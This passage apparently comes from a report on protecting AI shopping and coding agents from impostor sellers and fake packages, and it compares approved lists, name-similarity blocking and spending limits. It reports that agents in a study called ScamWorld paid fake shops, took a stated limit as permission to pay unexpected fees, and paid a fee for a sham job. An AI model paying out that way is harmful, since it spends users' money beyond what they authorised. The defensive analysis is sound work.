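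### Approved sellers and spending limits

An agent that can pay only sellers on an approved list can't pay a clone, however convincing, provided that the list contains the right accounts and the agent can't change it. But the agent also can't buy from anyone new without asking, which would hold up 30 purchases a year for the user in the last example. Similarly, if a company lets its coding agents install only approved packages, developers have to wait whenever they need something else.

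SkillFence suggests a milder rule. It disabled only skills whose names resembled one the user already wanted. A shopping agent could likewise reject any site that uses the name of a retailer the user knows but has a different address, and still allow unfamiliar shops with their own names. This would occasionally block an honest reseller or the retailer's real overseas shop. It also wouldn't stop fake shops with invented brands, which fooled the agents in ScamWorld more often than impersonators did.

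Spending limits cap the loss to an impostor, though they don't help identify one. They work only if the payment system enforces them, because some agents in ScamWorld took a limit in the user's request as permission to pay unexpected fees. A limit that specifies what the money is for makes this misreading less likely. "Up to £150 for the bag and £10 for delivery" doesn't cover a release fee, whereas "up to £200" might seem to.

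A low spending limit on each purchase blocks expensive but legitimate purchases and still lets small frauds through. One ScamWorld agent paid $8 to activate an account for a supposed job, which few limits would have stopped. A monthly limit helps against repeated small charges, though it can also hold up an ordinary purchase late in the month.

Spending limits don't protect passwords or files. The nearest equivalent for software is to run new packages and tools in an isolated environment without access to the user's passwords and keys, but tools that need those keys can't run that way.
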